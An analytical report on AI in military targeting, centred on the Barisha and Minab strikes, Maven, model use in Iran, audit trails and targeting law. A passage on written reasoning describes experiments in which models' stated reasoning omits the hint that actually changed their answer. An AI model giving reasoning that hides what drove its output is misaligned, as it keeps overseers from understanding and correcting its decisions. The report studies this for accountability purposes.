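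Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) describes a test in which models had to work out which simulated social media accounts belonged to the same person. Claude Mythos Preview took about 11 minutes on average to assess a sample of 37,000 words, which a human analyst would need about two and a half hours just to read. A model could therefore assess a sample of that size within the 14.4 minutes available per target in the hypothetical headquarters, but a human reviewer could not finish reading it.

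The same research shows how a plausible connection can lead to the wrong location. In a test of locating people from their posts, two models found a surname in a memorial message for a user's grandmother and searched family records. They identified the right metropolitan area for the family but placed the user 87 to 95 kilometres from the correct home.

The Pentagon has tried tools that come closer to checking targets. Its center for civilian protection says it developed a "civilian environment layer" for Maven and an AI assistant that together cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97 percent in an Army exercise. Shoker and Dorsey object that saving time is different from improving accuracy, and ask what evidence there is of better outcomes for civilians. The center's staff also shrank from roughly 40 people to nine during 2025, which leaves fewer people to follow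 up on what the software finds.

A checker can be useful even if it is often wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that it flags 80 percent of the 50 wrong targets in a list of 1,000 and 10 percent of the 950 right ones. Staff would reread 135 folders, 40 of them for wrong targets. That is far better than rereading all 1,000, provided staff don't tire of the 95 false alarms and start dismissing the correct flags too.

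The checker also has to work from different evidence. If it reads the original reports and looks for anything that contradicts the folder, it could find the informant's message that the rockets had gone. If it reads only the first model's summary, its agreement has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so it adds almost no evidence that the folder is right.

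## Two strikes traced back: Barisha and Minab

Outsiders can seldom trace a mistaken strike back to the original mistake, because armed forces keep their target folders secret. Journalists and investigators have uncovered enough about two American attacks to try. In October 2019, US forces fired on a vehicle in the Syrian village of Barisha after software detected it. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war on Iran, missiles hit a girls' school in the city of Minab. No public evidence shows that a language model caused either attack. The software at Barisha used computer vision, and the dispute over Minab concerns how far staff relied on the Maven Smart System as a whole.

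### A vehicle in Barisha

While American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, three farm labourers were driving home from an olive press about 300 metres away. Shabibi (2026) reconstructs the attack on them in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars. Most American surveillance was focused on the compound. Project Maven's computer vision detected the labourers' vehicle, which human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo died. Their friend Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand.

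Barakat described the attack to NPR in 2019. The evidence for the software's role comes from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, which came out only this year. It is still unknown what the software displayed, what the commander believed about the vehicle, and whether anyone tried to find out who was inside.

If the software only marked a vehicle, it was correct, and the mistake would have been a person's inference that the vehicle was a threat. But without the detection, the three men might well have driven on unnoticed. Software can therefore contribute to a wrongful death without making an error, and this detection would count as a success in a test of Maven's accuracy.

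The US military rejected Barakat's claim. It opened a second review after an NPR investigation but never released the results. For almost seven years, Barakat and the reporters who took up the case had no public evidence that AI was involved, so they had little reason to ask how the commander had used it.

### Civilian harm in Somalia

Maven's algorithms reached Iraq and Syria in December 2017, along with Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia from which US special forces operated. By then, the United States had been carrying out raids and drone strikes in Somalia for more than a decade, mainly against the armed group Al Shabaab.

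Shabibi's analysis found that civilian harm in Somalia increased after Maven arrived, and it found no evidence for the claim that Maven made targeting more accurate or reduced harm. The Intercept published the investigation as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*.

The increase does not show that Maven was the cause. The number of strikes that used its algorithms is classified, so nobody outside the military can compare those strikes with the rest. President Trump also loosened the rules for attacks in parts of Somalia in March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, and American forces then struck more often. At the same rate of civilian deaths per strike, more strikes would kill more civilians whatever software the forces used.

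Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than Iraq, Syria or Afghanistan. Loose control could explain both why the military tried new software there and why more civilians were harmed. The same gaps in the data make it just as hard to show that Maven saved lives, because deaths might have risen even further without it. A list of the strikes that used Maven would let researchers begin to separate these explanations.

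### How a school stayed in the target database

The building in Minab was once part of a naval complex of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. American records classified it as a military naval facility, and that classification was probably accurate when someone first recorded it.

By 2017, new walls and separate entrances had apparently cut the building off from the base, and a commercial satellite image from 2018 showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. These details come from *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), which retells Bloomberg's September 2026 investigation. Erfan's newsletter is openly partisan, but Bloomberg's sources included officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased inquiry.

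An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. According to The Decoder's summary of the Los Angeles Times investigation, the tool had no link to the official target database, and the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry. Bloomberg also reported the 2019 note. It isn't publicly known whether the analyst told anyone directly, or whether the later reviewers could have seen the note.

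In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticized long-standing deficiencies in the database, an ageing system known as MIDB. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which oversees MIDB, had also long paid less attention to Iran's navy than to Iran's missiles, China and North Korea, according to The New York Times (2026). When Trump made Iran's navy a top priority of the war, the military needed records that the agency had had less reason to keep current.

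The age of the imagery may explain less than the first reports suggested. The New York Times reported that the imagery used for the target was seven years old, so it would date from about 2019. If the image from 2018 already showed a playground, the 2019 imagery should have shown one too. Perhaps an analyst looked at it expecting a naval building and saw one, or nobody looked at it again and everyone relied on the written entry. A newer photograph would have helped only in the second case, and only if it had prompted someone to look.

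### The last checks

US Central Command officers created the strike's coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to preliminary military findings reported by the New York Times and carried by the Oman Observer in *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026). Two sources told Reuters (2026) the same day that outdated targeting data may have been to blame.

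Less is known about what happened between the database entry and the launch. Former military leaders described the usual procedure to Albergotti (2026) for the Semafor article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. The complex had probably been on a list that Central Command had built over decades and whose entries military lawyers had scrutinized. Reviewers would normally have looked at it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the launch. If something had seemed odd, they could have asked for computer vision to compare old and new images of the site. Nobody has established publicly whether they did.

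It is also unclear whether Central Command asked for target vetting, which is optional. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a new campaign, but this opinion about good practice doesn't show what Central Command did. Vetting might not have saved the school anyway, because if the agency had checked the building against its own database, it would have found the same outdated entry and confirmed it.

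The staff were also short of time. Bloomberg reported that an order for an extensive assault came in the last days of February, and that Maven helped condense hours of work on target lists into minutes. Time pressure can explain a poor final check, but not why the entry had been wrong for years. A busy headquarters would be most inclined to approve long-prepared targets like Minab quickly.

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also called targeting a dying career field that had declined during two decades of counterterrorism. As early as 2017, he could barely find people to fill the jobs.

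### The strike and the dead

The evidence for the strike itself is strong, though the exact toll is unsettled. Airwars (2026) records that at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school and an adjacent pharmacy on the morning of 28 February, killing at least 157 people and wounding at least 95. A UN fact-finding mission put the dead at more than 150, about 120 of them children, and identified the weapons as Tomahawk cruise missiles, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026).

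Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission also concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, and ruled out a stray missile or damage from an attack on the base next door. This agrees with the American preliminary findings, which described a targeting mistake. The missiles seem to have hit where officers aimed them, so an inquiry has to explain why those officers thought the building was military.

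### Humans, AI or both

The public began to suspect AI within days, partly because of reports that the military had used Claude in the capture of Nicolás Maduro. Albergotti's article, published on 18 March, rejected that explanation. Its sources blamed the people who gather intelligence, study satellite photographs and maintain target lists for missing changes at the site or failing to enter them in the database.

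Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this error. An internet search could have revealed the school, and Reuters had found it in Iranian business listings. That is a good argument for searching public records automatically, but a weaker one for having AI read images, since Claude Opus 5.5 marked this same school as a target in most trials in the Vals AI tests.

Six months after the Semafor article, Bloomberg's sources attributed a larger role to AI. Officials involved in the inquiry said that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staff cuts and overreliance on AI had all contributed. Some Central Command personnel had reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it did not.

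Some headlines went much further. In Erfan's, the Pentagon "blames AI", and *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, a French summary, presents Palantir's AI as the cause of the strike. The text under both headlines lists AI as one of several contributing factors.

The March and September accounts are largely compatible. In both, people left a wrong entry in a database, and nothing in Bloomberg's account suggests that Maven invented the target or changed its classification. The later account adds that some staff may have checked less carefully because they thought the software was checking for them. If so, they made an error of omission, like the students in the flight simulator.

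Whether their trust was reasonable depends on what they had been told. If trainers or manuals had said that Maven would detect outdated intelligence, the staff had some excuse, and the people who wrote or approved that claim would be accountable for it. If the staff had assumed it themselves, they and the commanders who let the assumption stand would be more at fault. The published accounts do not say where the expectation came from or how many people shared it.

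Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence that its software was at fault. Its claim about the data fits the rest of the record, since the wrong entry was the government's. But the statement also means that Palantir did not regard finding such mistakes as its job, while some users apparently thought Maven was doing it.

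After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers have missed. The addition suggests that such a check was technically feasible, though it doesn't prove that the earlier version was defective. The new functions will be of limited use if they can read only the records that were already wrong. To catch another error like the one at Minab, they would need access to tools like the one that held the 2019 note, or to recent images and public listings.

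Larry Lewis told O'Connor (2026), in the Newsweek analysis *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that such functions came late because militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so companies don't supply them. Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, also said that civilian deaths had often come from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI could speed up such errors if it merely copied how the military already worked.

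### What a language model could have done

Investigators examined whether AI models, data-processing programs or other technical means of gathering intelligence had caused the mistake, The New York Times reported in March. The newspaper wrote that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Albergotti described Claude's role as scanning and summarizing documents.

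Neither description links Claude to the decision about the school. Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran*, citing the same New York Times reporting, says this attack did not necessarily use Maven's Claude-powered functions. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concludes that a chatbot like Claude apparently played no decisive role in selecting the target. The Decoder repeats the claim that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but even if true, this does not show that the school was one of them. The building had been in American records for years, so finding it did not require a model.

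A language model could still have played a smaller role. An officer might have asked Claude to summarize the file on the naval complex, including its outdated classification. Or a model might have ranked the complex near the top of a list because the navy was a priority. There is no public evidence that either happened. Bloomberg's sources blamed overreliance on Maven as a whole, and their account gives no reason to single out the language model.

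### The cuts to civilian-protection staff

Congress had created a Pentagon office to prevent such accidents, according to OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). This office, the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, lost most of its staff during 2025. Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon, under orders from Hegseth, dismantled most of its units for reducing civilian harm and cut their staff by about 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people across the department.

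At Central Command, the team went from ten people to one. No civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike. One person could hardly have reviewed everything on the first day's list, since even a minute for each of 1,000 targets would take almost 17 hours.

The cuts removed people who had a better chance than most of finding the error. Their job would have been to ask who lived, worked or studied near a target, and a search for schools around the naval base might have turned up the school. A full team might still have missed it, because ten people would have had 100 targets each and the wrong entry had already passed several reviews before the cuts.

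Military experts told Albergotti that Central Command would have removed the building from its list if anyone had identified it as a school. A link between two databases, an internet search or a careful look at the 2018 image could each have shown that it was one. It is hard to say how much of the blame belongs to AI, because ending the overreliance on Maven might have prevented the strike, but so might correcting the database without changing Maven.

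The changes reported since the strike are mostly technical. Palantir has updated Maven, and the Pentagon announced an initiative on AI agents after the Los Angeles Times report. Erfan, retelling the Bloomberg investigation, mentions no new review procedure at Central Command and does not say whether its civilian-harm team has grown again. Without more staff, the command could end up with longer lists of problems from the new software and nobody free to investigate them.

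### The UN mission's conclusion

The UN Human Rights Council set up the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran in 2022. In a September 2026 report, the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that US forces had struck the school in an indiscriminate attack amounting to a war crime. It reached a similar conclusion about a strike the same day on a sports centre in Lamerd. Central Command has denied responsibility for the Lamerd strike.

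The mission faulted the United States for not updating its information about the Minab school in its targeting databases and for not confirming that the building was a military objective. It called this more than "mere negligence", according to the Reuters story in Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). It said that the United States had acted recklessly and had attacked "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". It found no evidence that the school was used for military purposes and considered it clearly identifiable as civilian.

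The finding of awareness is the most contestable part. The analyst who wrote the 2019 note knew that the building had changed, but the officers who created the coordinates may never have seen the note. But the military knew that its target data could be badly out of date, and a command that attacks using such data without checking it can reasonably be said to accept a risk. The dispute is over whether that general knowledge amounts to awareness of a substantial risk to this building. The mission attributed awareness to the United States as a whole, which leaves open whether any one officer was reckless enough to be guilty of a crime.

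The Asser Institute, a Dutch centre for international law, takes an even stricter view. It argues that the failure to take precautions was so obvious, and its result so foreseeable, that the people who chose the target could hardly deny that they at least consciously accepted the risk. But if the officers relied on the database entry and never looked at the 2018 photograph in which the danger looks obvious, they may have been badly careless without consciously accepting the risk. Their messages and testimony would be better evidence of what they knew than the photograph is.

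The mission had no access to Iran. For its whole report, which also covers Iran's killing of protesters, it interviewed 73 witnesses and studied satellite images, videos, expert information and 75 documents from the Iranian government. The mission's chair, Sara Hossain, said when she presented the report that further investigation was needed, according to the transcript in UN Geneva's *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran* (2026). These methods were well suited to examining the physical evidence about the school, but it is much harder for outside investigators to establish the state of mind of American officers.

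The report is not legally binding, though prosecutors or courts could later use its findings. The White House dismissed the Human Rights Council as unserious and said only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility because the United States had withdrawn from the council. Neither reply addressed the evidence about the building.

### An inquiry that remains secret

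Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible, according to Bloomberg's sources. An unnamed official told the Associated Press that the military almost immediately had evidence that the school site had been struck (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). But Trump first suggested that Iran was to blame.

By 11 March, a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault, and the military had opened a formal investigation. OPB reported that the investigation would include interviews with everyone involved, from planners and commanders to those who carried out the strike. On 12 March, Human Rights Watch (2026) called on the United States to publish the findings and to discipline or prosecute those responsible.

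The investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April, according to a CNN story that KEYT carried. An official told CNN that the command then needed more time because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. On 19 May, Central Command's chief said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026).

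The official's explanation is plausible, since a full inquiry would have to cover a database from the 1980s, a note from 2019 and decisions made in the last days of February, but it becomes less convincing with time. Officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months, and the preliminary finding of American fault did not depend on tracing every cause.

In June, Trump publicly cited the investigation in saying that "nobody" had purposely attacked the school, although the evidence for that conclusion remained secret. Members of Congress demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon moved the inquiry to a higher level but had not released its findings by 26 November, according to O'Connor. It is not publicly known whether the military has disciplined anyone.

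## Audit trails

Nobody outside the Pentagon can tell whether a language model summarized the file on the Minab school. Investigators inside may be able to, depending on what the software recorded while people were using it.

An audit trail is a record complete enough for an outsider to reconstruct how people reached a decision. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) would also require the record to be chronological, reveal tampering, and connect technical facts, such as which model version was running, with human decisions, such as who approved its use. Its examples are an imaginary bank and hospital, where people investigating a harmful error would find the evidence scattered across tracking tools, configuration files and emails.

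### Logging, traceability, explainability and reproducibility

Logging means recording events as they happen. Traceability is the ability to work back from a result to the versions, settings, data and people behind it. A system is explainable if someone can give a true and understandable reason for a particular output, and reproducible if the same inputs produce the same output.

A headquarters can have logging, traceability, explainability or reproducibility without the others. It might log every search in one system and every approval in another, with no shared reference number, so that nobody can match a search to a strike. It might trace the sentence "the building stores rockets" to a model version and eleven reports but be unable to explain why the model wrote it. A perfectly reproducible model could still write the same false sentence every time it is given the same reports.

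Traceability is the most useful of the four for accountability. A board of inquiry doesn't need to understand how the model works internally to establish that an analyst never opened the informant's report. Explanations are much harder to get. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute told Air & Space Forces Magazine that it is almost impossible to understand how an AI planning tool reaches a decision. Conventional planning involves many people with different expertise who check one another, and an inquiry can question each of them.

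### Nine records for one warehouse

In the invented warehouse case, a full record of the model's part in the target file would have nine entries.

| Record | Entry in the warehouse file | What an inquiry could not tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and settings | The version installed on 3 June, default settings | Which other targets the same version had described |
| Standing instructions | Summarize each site in 100 words, military use first | Whether the headquarters had encouraged omissions |
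| Question | "Confirm that the warehouse still supplies the rocket crews" | Whether the analyst had invited the answer |
| Documents retrieved, with dates | Eleven reports, the newest four months old | Whether the model had the report that the rockets were gone |
| Tools used | Two archive searches, for "rocket" and "warehouse" | Why the search missed that report |
| Output | "The building probably stores rockets" | What the model wrote before anyone changed it |
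| Human edits | The analyst deleted "probably" | Who turned a guess into a fact |
| Time spent | Analyst six minutes, commander fifty seconds, no originals opened | Whether anyone had time to check |
| Approval | The commander's name, the time, and the warning about old images on the screen | Who approved the strike, and what that person could see |

The list of retrieved documents may be the most valuable entry in an audit trail. If the informant's report never reached the archive, the fault lies with whoever handles incoming reports. If it was in the archive and the search missed it, an inquiry should question the people who set up the search. If the model received the report and left it out, the problem is the model or the way someone tested it. All three failures produce the same summary, so without the list an inquiry could not tell which one to fix. In this case, the informant's report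 about the quarry contained neither search term, so the search would have missed it.

A thin record also tends to push blame onto the last person in the chain. If the file held only the final text and the commander's name, an inquiry could question only the commander, even though the analyst deleted the word that might have prompted a second look. An Australian officer may be in a similar position. The Cove describes commanders who have ninety seconds to decide and must answer for AI recommendations they "neither built nor reviewed, and cannot fully audit".

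The model version matters because forces sometimes use several models at once. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) describes a sworn declaration that the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer gave in June 2026 in a lawsuit against xAI. The officer stated that a government version of xAI's Grok had contributed to work in Maven that sent "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours" during the war on Iran. Sources had already told journalists that Claude was used in Maven during the same war. Unless Maven recorded which model wrote each text, an investigator who found a faulty summary would not know which company's model to test.

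### Answers that vary and models that disappear

A language model may answer the same question differently each time because the software usually picks each word partly at random from the most likely candidates. Developers can turn off most of this randomness, but small differences in how computers process requests can still change the text. The headquarters has to save the original answer because it may not be able to reproduce it.

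Rerunning the question can still show how often the fault occurs. Suppose the model received the quarry report but left it out of its summary, and investigators give the same version the same question and documents 100 times. If 60 of the summaries omit the report, ordinary testing should have revealed the fault, and the people who approved the tool should explain why they did so. If only one summary omits it, staff could hardly have expected the omission for this building, though about ten such omissions would occur across 1,000 similar files.

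That experiment requires the old model. The Pentagon wants new models within 30 days of their release and has stopped using Anthropic's products, so anyone who wants to rerun a Claude summary from February must find a working copy of that version. They would also need the same instructions, search indexes and safety rules, because these affect the answer too. Ojewale and colleagues want organizations to give each of them its own version number. A contract could require the supplier to keep every version that a force has used for targeting, or the force could store copies itself.

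### Long chains of automated steps

A model working as an agent may run dozens of searches, save notes and hand parts of the job to other models before a person sees anything. Joseph Chapa, the military ethicist who testified to the Lantos commission in September, warned that it can be difficult to reconstruct how a complex system produced a recommendation, Oliverio reported.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to record such work, proposes storing the record as a graph. Each piece of evidence and each step is a point, and links show which step used or produced what. An investigator could start from the sentence about rockets and follow the links back to a report, or find that the links don't reach one.

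The survey lists agents' memories and work divided between several agents as unsolved problems. If one agent saved a note in April that the warehouse held rockets, and another reused it in June, the June log might contain the note but not its origin, which would make the note look like a new source.

### Written reasoning

Many models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 have shown that this text can be a poor guide to what produced the answer, so a record that files it as the explanation may be wrong. In a typical test, researchers ask a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the change, yet the written reasoning often argues for the option without mentioning the hint.

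In the warehouse file, the word "confirm" in the analyst's question might have swayed the model's answer, even though the model's reasoning was about trucks and crates. Asking the model afterwards why it gave that answer wouldn't settle whether it did, because the model would generate a new explanation that might be just as incomplete.

Staff should save the model's reasoning. It may contain an obvious mistake, such as confusing two buildings, and investigators can test its claims. If the reasoning gives night-time trucks as the deciding factor, investigators can remove mentions of the trucks from the documents and see whether the model's answer changes. But if the reasoning doesn't mention a factor, that is only weak evidence that the factor played no part.

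### What no log can show

An audit trail can show that a commander took fifty seconds to approve an operation, but not whether the commander spent that time weighing an agency's warning or talking on the phone about fuel. A record of which documents the commander opened can't show whether the commander thought about them. Opening few documents doesn't prove carelessness either, because an officer who has studied the town for a year may need to open very little.

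Logs can show that a review didn't happen more reliably than they can show that it did. For example, if a log shows that a reviewer opened a forty-page folder for only twelve seconds, the reviewer can't have read it in that time. Records of many decisions also reveal more than the record of one. In the hospital example of Ojewale and colleagues, investigators would want to know how often doctors accepted the model's drafts with hardly any edits. Similarly, if a commander has approved 400 targets without refusing one or opening an original report, that pattern deserves an explanation, even though each approval might be defensible.

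Much of what matters also happens away from the software, such as a conversation in a corridor where a superior demands forty folders by noon. According to Just Security, reporting by July indicated that commanders had bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the Minab strike. A log of each warning and who dismissed it could confirm or refute that, but it might not include the reason. Investigators would still need witnesses, photographs or a visit to establish who was in the warehouse, because no record inside the headquarters can show that.

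### The duty to investigate

Under customary international law, states must investigate war crimes their own forces may have committed and, where appropriate, prosecute the suspects. The Geneva Conventions also require states to search for people suspected of the gravest violations. Under Pentagon Directive 2311.01, as issued in 2020, personnel must report incidents when credible information suggests a violation of the law of war, and those incidents must be investigated.

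The treaties do not say which computer records a force must keep, but the duty to investigate is hard to fulfil without them, because the evidence has to be recorded before anybody suspects a crime. Suppose a headquarters believes it has hit a rocket store, but the strike has killed carpenters. Their families may need three months to get a complaint to someone who will act on it. If the software deletes its logs after thirty days, the investigators will have to rely on the ruined building and the commander's memory.

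An honest mistake is not a war crime, but a force still has reason to investigate, because the records are the main evidence that the mistake was honest. A force that routinely discards its records cannot clear its own officers or convince anyone else that it has investigated.

### Rules in force

In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI, one of which is that its systems should be "traceable". This means that relevant staff should understand the technology, and developers should use "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedure and documentation". The principle mainly concerns how people build and document a tool. A thoroughly documented model could satisfy it even if the headquarters kept no copy of what the model wrote about a target.

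Other existing rules also don't require the military to record each recommendation a model makes. The 2026 defence act requires a standard framework for assessing the AI models that the Pentagon uses, according to LawAI, but assessing a model doesn't create a record of its individual recommendations. Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act will require automatic logging in high-risk systems, but the act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. In its AI risk framework, NIST, the American standards agency, asks organizations to keep records that support investigations, but the framework is voluntary. The most relevant American rule is probably the targeting manual's older requirement that analysts cite their sources in the target folder, though an analyst who cited only the model's summary would defeat the purpose of that requirement.

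### Rules that Congress is considering

Two U.S. Senate bills from June 2026 would require almost the same records. Senator Mark Kelly's bill lists target selection data, "decision logic" and the actions of human operators, in enough detail for a review after an attack. Senator Adam Schiff's bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, adds the name of the commander accountable for the attack and requires secure logging before a system enters service. It would also write the 2020 principles into law as they stood on 1 January 2025, and the public would see any revision at least 30 days before it took effect.

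Both bills are hard to apply to language models. A conventional program may have decision rules that can be printed out, such as one that gives five points to a vehicle of a certain length near a launch site. A language model has billions of numbers and perhaps some written reasoning, which may not match how the model produced its output. A supplier could hand over that reasoning and claim to have complied. It would be more useful to require a list of the documents the model was given, the question it was asked and its output, which an inspector could check. Schiff's record-keeping rules also apply only to weapon systems, so they might not cover a chatbot that summarizes reports for a headquarters.

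Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill, would apply better to the warehouse example because it expressly covers "intelligence fusion or target recommendation for lethal operations". Before such a tool entered operational use, a senior official would have to ensure that its logs and record retention were sufficient for investigations. Decision-makers would also get access to the basis for important outputs, "to the extent technically feasible".

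Gillibrand's bill would make AI contractors report incidents such as stolen models, tampered data and deceptive behaviour, some within 72 hours and others within seven days. They probably wouldn't have to disclose that a language model's summary omitted an informant's report, even though such an omission can lead to deaths. In October a bipartisan group of senators proposed further reporting requirements for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

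According to the summary in the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, the committee's text for the defence bill would require rules on auditability for AI that can "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions to use force. That wording clearly covers decision support, but the Pentagon would decide what auditability means. Just Security's comparison found that the Senate proposals give little guidance on what records to keep to reconstruct an AI-assisted decision. None deals with investigations after a strike, and few require reports of civilian harm or of staff relying too heavily on the software. The nine entries in the warehouse file would fill much of this gap.

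### Who holds the records

The armed force should hold most of the warehouse file, including the question, the documents, the edits and the approval. Palantir, as the integrator of Maven, would know when it changed the way the platform searches. The model company has the training records, the test results and perhaps the only copies of old versions of the model, but it may not see how a force uses the model on a classified network. A US official said that Anthropic had to ask about the Venezuelan raid, though the company denied it.

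An inquiry would need to link these records. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that organizations agree on shared identifiers, so that an investigator can use a version number in the force's log to find the right test results at the supplier. Without shared identifiers, the supplier could blame the data and the force could blame the model, with no records to prove either claim.

### Who can see them

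Military investigators have the widest access. They can read secret folders and order personnel to produce documents. But they belong to the organization under investigation, and they may need a company's help to test a model. Schiff's bill would let cleared Pentagon staff audit the systems it covers, but these auditors would also lack independence.

Inspectors general investigate government departments from within and have more independence from commanders. The Pentagon's inspector general can see classified files, but the defense secretary may block an investigation on national security grounds and must then give Congress reasons. Inspectors general's findings can also stay secret. An amendment by Representative William Keating, listed by the House Armed Services Committee, would require the release of an inspector general's evaluation of targeting in the Southern Command area, which covers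 most of Latin America.

Legislators can demand records, but the executive decides what to hand over unless Congress is prepared for a long dispute. The Minab findings remain unpublished despite Congress's demands. Kelly's bill would give the defence committees a classified briefing twice a year on trends in AI incidents. Members would learn how often models had gone wrong, but not necessarily what happened at a particular school or warehouse, and they could not discuss the details in public.

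Courts have strong formal powers, but those powers have practical limits. A court-martial can examine classified evidence under special procedures. In a civil case, the US government can invoke the state secrets privilege to withhold evidence, and the case may fail without it. An international court has no practical way to seize a file from an American headquarters. The declaration about Grok, which came from a lawsuit against the company, shows that litigation can still reveal facts.

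Victims usually see none of the audit trail. Barakat, who survived the Barisha attack, had no public evidence of the software's role for more than six years. Without naming an informant, a force could give survivors a short unclassified account of what it thought it was attacking, why it was wrong and whether software contributed to the error. Few of the secrets in the warehouse file concern these points.

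Outsiders can check whether a record has been altered, even if the record is secret. Software can compute a short code, called a hash, from each entry and the hash before it. If someone later adds the word "probably" to an analyst's text, that entry's hash changes, and so does every later one. The headquarters could send the latest hash each day to an inspector general or a congressional committee. The recipient couldn't read the file from the hash but could later use the hash to detect any change to the file. This method wouldn't detect an entry that was false from the start.

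Shoker and Dorsey go further and want independent overseers who can audit both the software and the way people work with it. They also think states should have to show, verifiably, that their use of AI is lawful. Outsiders with security clearance could do some of this auditing without publishing target folders, but a government would have to accept judgements from people it does not command.

### Cost, security and self-protection

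Storing the text of audit logs costs little. If the text behind one recommendation takes a megabyte, 1,000 targets a day produce one gigabyte a day, which fits on a phone. Satellite images take far more space, but the log can point to the copies that the force already keeps. Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source library that adds such logging to ordinary projects with little extra work, though this would be harder at a headquarters with many old, separate systems. Storing every retired model and paying people to read the logs would cost more.

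Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that controls on AI planning tools shouldn't unnecessarily constrain them and lead to missed opportunities. That is a serious concern about approvals and extra reviews, but it applies less to logging, because software can record a search or an edit without making anyone wait.

Operational security is a stronger objection. An enemy who stole the complete log could learn who the informants are, what the force doesn't know, and which questions mislead the model. Target folders already contain many of these secrets, so the added risk comes mainly from collecting everything in one place. A force can reduce that risk by splitting the store, limiting who may search it, and recording every search. The remaining risk may justify delaying outsiders' access during a campaign, but it doesn't justify keeping no record.

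People who know that an inquiry may read what they write will also write for the inquiry. Analysts may attach a warning to every target so that they can later say they warned about any strike that goes wrong. Officers may move awkward conversations to the telephone, or have a language model draft a page of careful reasons for an approval that took ten seconds. Asking staff for more written justifications would make this worse. Automatic records of what people opened, changed and approved are harder to embellish.

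Kelly's bill would model its incident register on aviation safety reporting, which depends on people reporting their own mistakes and generally gives them some protection when they do. An analyst who notices before an attack that the target is a carpenters' workshop should have that protection, or the next near miss will go unreported. The protection can't cover the records of a strike that killed seven people, because a prosecutor may need them. The force would have to keep the register separate from the strike records and tell its staff in advance which records are protected.

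## The legal duty to verify a target

An audit trail might show that nobody at the headquarters opened the informant's report about the quarry. Whether that omission broke the law depends on how much an attacker must check before a strike. States wrote the rules for such checks decades before language models existed.

### The treaty and its customary counterparts

The fullest version of the rules is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and has more than 170 parties. Article 51 forbids attacks on civilians and contains the proportionality rule. Under Article 52, a building is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The warehouse met both conditions while it held rockets but stopped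 meeting them once the armed group left and the carpenters moved in, even though nothing in the folder had changed.

Article 57 requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is not civilian. They must choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, and must call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. If several targets would bring a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least. These duties fall on the staff who plan a strike as well as on the commander.

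The United States and Iran signed the protocol in 1977 but never ratified it, and Israel never signed. All three are still bound by customary law, the rules states follow because they believe the law requires it. In its 2005 study of customary law, the International Committee of the Red Cross lists the proportionality rule as Rule 14 and the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target as Rule 16.

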